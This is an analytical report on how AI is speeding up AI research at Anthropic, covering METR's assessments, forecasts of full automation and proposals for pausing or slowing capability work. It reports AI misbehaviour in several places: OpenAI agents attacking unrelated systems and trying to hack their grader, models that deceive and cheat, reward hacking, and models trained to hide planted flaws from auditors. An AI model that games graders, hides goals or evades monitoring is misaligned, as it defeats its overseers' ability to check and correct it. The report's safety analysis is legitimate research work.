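The most detailed public estimate of the speedup in capability research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving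 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

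*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it, and they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

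Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR said the acceleration might not extend to messier work, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

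Other measures of the speedup are much larger. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

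Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than overall progress has. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. For example, if algorithms accounted for half of past progress, they must now improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.
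2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. In a simple economic model that treats the two as equally important, the rate of improvement is proportional to √(labour × compute). With no extra compute, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need even more labour to keep up the new pace.

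Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold speedup in labour, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff informally report. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If algorithms had to improve only twice as fast, the second step would give four times the labour instead of nine.

A square-root model also predicts a larger speedup for alignment than Amdahl's law does. If progress depended equally on agents' work and human judgement, twenty times as much work by agents would make it 4.5 times faster, compared with 1.9 times under Amdahl's law. The higher estimate could be realistic for problems like the weak-to-strong task, where many attempts made up for a lack of research taste. It would be too optimistic where studies share the same hidden flaw, because running more of them can't replace the judgement needed to spot it.

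### Why capability research suits search

In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt explains that companies can train models to do AI research by giving them small research problems, such as training a language model on eight chips, and rewarding them for improving the result. They can do the same with image classifiers, video generators and many other kinds of model. He expects the skills to carry over to full-scale research fairly well, though not perfectly. Improvements in machine learning also tend to add up without interfering with each other, so a search can collect them one at a time.

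Greenblatt thinks machine learning depends less on deep abstractions than mathematics does. Scaling laws were among the field's most important ideas, yet he says people can explain them quickly. He thinks today's models mainly lack a feel for the details of experiments, such as which training approach is likely to work, which they could plausibly learn by practicing on small problems.

Patel was sceptical in that conversation but has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI's success in mathematics previews what will happen in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and often care about a conjecture mainly because proving it might lead to new concepts. AI companies mostly want a recipe that makes a model better, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Working through a long list of small,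 well-defined problems would therefore be worth more to an AI company than to mathematics.

He also points to how quickly the work is changing. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

Some alignment research resembles capability research under Patel's distinction. A method that really makes a model less sycophantic is useful even if nobody understands why it works. But to decide whether a much more capable model is hiding a goal, people would need to know why a test worked on earlier models and whether the same reason still applies.

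One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that Patel had skipped the hardest part of capability research, which is turning a vague aim into a metric that a search can improve without gaming it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he replied that good metrics already exist. The most basic is a model's error when predicting text it has never seen, which developers try to reduce in the first stage of training. Others include how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. An improvement in general ability tends to improve results on several such tests. For instance, researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also works well for generating text and images.

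Wu also argued that much of the progress depends on better data. Patel agrees, and cites a study he helped fund, which found that data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026 than changes in model architecture did. But most of the gains came from better filtering and better synthetic data, which don't require machine learning researchers to be experts in other subjects. Patel expects AI to be able to do this work too.

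His answer is fairly convincing for capability research, although Epoch's test suggests that models may still struggle to invent an important training method. His answer also sharpens the contrast with alignment research. A model that predicts text more accurately or learns games faster is more capable, but it may be no more honest. Capability researchers can measure prediction accuracy and learning speed in every new generation of models, while alignment researchers have no general measure they can trust as much.

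### How soon could AI do the research itself?

Forecasts differ by more than a decade. The events in the table are not quite the same, so the dates are only roughly comparable:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | About a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down |
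| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | A 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years, with a median of 2040 for full automation |

Greenblatt made his forecast before METR's assessment came out. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so he may now expect full automation sooner.

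Erdil explains his slower forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). An intelligence explosion without much more hardware would require AIs to keep finding better ways to use the same computing power and roughly the same real-world data. Each improvement would have to help them find the next, for many rounds before progress stalled. He thinks the evidence so far is too weak to make that likely. Kokotajlo disagrees and puts the chance above 50%. Both agree that even Erdil's lower estimate is high enough to require a serious plan.

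METR's finding of no obvious bottlenecks counts against Erdil's view, but only for the coming year and at one company. A doubling of progress is also much less than an explosion, which might mean ten years of progress in six months. If Erdil is right that limited compute will hold back progress, alignment could benefit. Researchers would have more time, and the shortage would affect them less because many of their experiments need less compute than capability experiments do.

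### Is alignment keeping up?

METR did not make a similar estimate for alignment research, but its staff examined whether Anthropic's models were safe. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training.

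The reviewers also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the confidential version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was relatively brief and used only Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could not investigate the models themselves.

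This is worrying alongside the November assessment. If a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, faster capability research removes that protection sooner. A developer would need new evidence about alignment or safeguards before the capabilities became dangerous, even if the current model's behaviour had not worsened.

Anthropic also seems to have underestimated its own speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also found that the public risk report understated how much progress had accelerated.

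Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. It is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads the METR assessment as evidence that Anthropic already has. This disagreement is a bad sign for harder assessments, such as establishing what a model would do with real power, because estimating a growth rate is much easier.

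The evidence from alignment research is more encouraging. In a hopeful post from January 2026, Leike described improving results in Anthropic's automated audits during 2025, while its models also became more capable. Chen and colleagues' agents have since taken days to find ways to reduce known failures, even in a model more capable than the agent itself. On problems like these, AI seems to help alignment research about as directly as it helps capability research.

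Both pieces of evidence concern behaviour that auditors know how to provoke and recognise. Jurkovic and colleagues doubted whether such audits would catch a more serious problem. Audit scores could therefore improve because alignment is keeping up on ordinary misbehaviour, even if it is falling behind on concealed misbehaviour.

Chen and colleagues also warn that harder failures may require longer training runs, which would slow the search. In its 48 hours, an agent could fit 96 half-hour runs one after another, but only two day-long runs. As in TasteVal, more chips would not fully make up for having fewer chances to learn from one run before starting the next. If a failure appeared only in the largest models or after weeks of use, even a perfect verifier would return its results slowly.

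### Does poor checking slow capability research too?

If Griffin is right that direct tests are much safer in capability research than in alignment, alignment would fall behind even if companies devoted equal effort to both, because AI would speed up capability research more. Better models alone would not remove the difference.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capability research also includes work that is hard to evaluate, such as choosing a research direction. Poor evaluation should therefore slow capability research too, and give companies a commercial reason to improve evaluation.

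In the bottleneck model, if agents could take over only 70% of capability research but still did half of alignment research, the dangerous model in the earlier example would arrive after 8 months instead of 3.5. The alignment work would take 6.3 months, so it would be ready in time.

Carlsmith does not think companies can count on weak evaluation to slow capability research enough, because much of that research aims to improve a number people can measure. Better evaluation may still come too late. METR's results support this caution, because capability research at Anthropic has accelerated even though agents still have trouble with its least measurable parts.

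In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They therefore recommend reforming institutions and preparing society to withstand harm.

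The slow adoption they predict would give alignment researchers more time to notice failures before people gave AI control of important systems. But an AI company can use a new model in its own research long before the rest of the economy has adapted to it. If the chasm keeps growing, the model's ability to improve capability scores will also grow faster than its ability to do the open-ended parts of alignment.

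### Proposals to slow capability research

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three things that developers need: progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain capability development when necessary. Restraint can make up for slow safety research, but it depends on risk evaluation, because a company must realise it needs to slow down.

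In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for improving capabilities more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". One of his reasons is that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer. Another is an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them.

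Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too limited to show the failures researchers most needed to study. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he expects an extra year or two of alignment research to greatly reduce the risk. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, followed by coordination between companies and then between governments. He does not propose stopping development.

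In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modelled these delays in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026):

| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research |
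|---|---|
| A 60–90 day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months |
| A 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks |

A company could continue its capability research with the previous AI model during the wait, which helps explain why the delays are so short. These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Anthropic also planned to delay one large training run by six weeks, and Lifland's model estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

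A waiting period could help alignment by more than the length of the delay. Amodei's proposed rule restricts only capability work, so alignment researchers could use the new model while capability researchers were still using the old one. In the bottleneck model, alignment researchers would temporarily have faster agents. The benefit would be small if human judgement remained the bottleneck, and the company would have to trust the new model before knowing how well aligned it was.

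Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks making superintelligence safe with high confidence would take many years. The United States does not lead China by that much, so a longer slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Lifland therefore wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

He would also rather limit the compute used for AI research than block a model until its safety measures are good enough. Inspectors could measure compute with some precision, but people would dispute whether safety measures are good enough. If people can't yet tell a good safety case from a bad one, a rule based on safety cases could let a dangerous model through.

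*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one leading company pause capability research by itself. Irving suggests that the company could move its capability researchers to alignment and product work during the pause, and resume training if its rivals did not follow. Moving researchers to alignment could directly help with a shortage of human judgement, as long as their skills carried over to the new problems. However, the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had responded, and Irving acknowledges that companies seldom act on such evidence.

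Christiano also wants AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He argues in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that if China could steal a model in the middle of an intelligence explosion, American companies would no longer be able to slow down, even if they saw their own models starting to misbehave. He was speaking as a private citizen, although he had recently joined OpenAI's board.

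His pause would therefore end before researchers had solved alignment. He thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AIs work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. The AIs would then have to do the hardest alignment research when progress was fastest and people had the least time to check their work.

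### Signs of a growing or shrinking lag

Scores on familiar safety benchmarks are a poor guide to whether alignment is keeping up, because developers can search for methods that improve them. The reasons reviewers give for considering a model safe are more informative. Alignment's lag would probably be shrinking if METR still judged the risk low after another large jump in capabilities, and could now attribute this mainly to alignment training and safeguards. The lag would be growing if reviewers still had to rely on what models couldn't do, while the list of those things got shorter.

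Blind audits would give a more precise measure. For each generation of models, one team could plant flaws using training methods the auditors had not seen, and train the models to hide those flaws. In AuditBench, agents found only about 22% of the flaws in the hardest group. If auditors found a larger share as models became more capable, that would be good evidence of progress. A falling share would be a warning even if ordinary audit scores improved.

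If a company produces a significantly better model every two months but takes three months to assess each one, its unfinished assessments will pile up or it will start to skip parts of them. Outside evaluators could record when the company first used each model for research and when it finished that model's safety assessment. They could also count the serious failures the company discovered only after that first use.

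METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capability and safety research. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. Doing this check every few months would show whether safety research's share was shrinking as capability research sped up. A larger share would help only if safety researchers had useful experiments to run.
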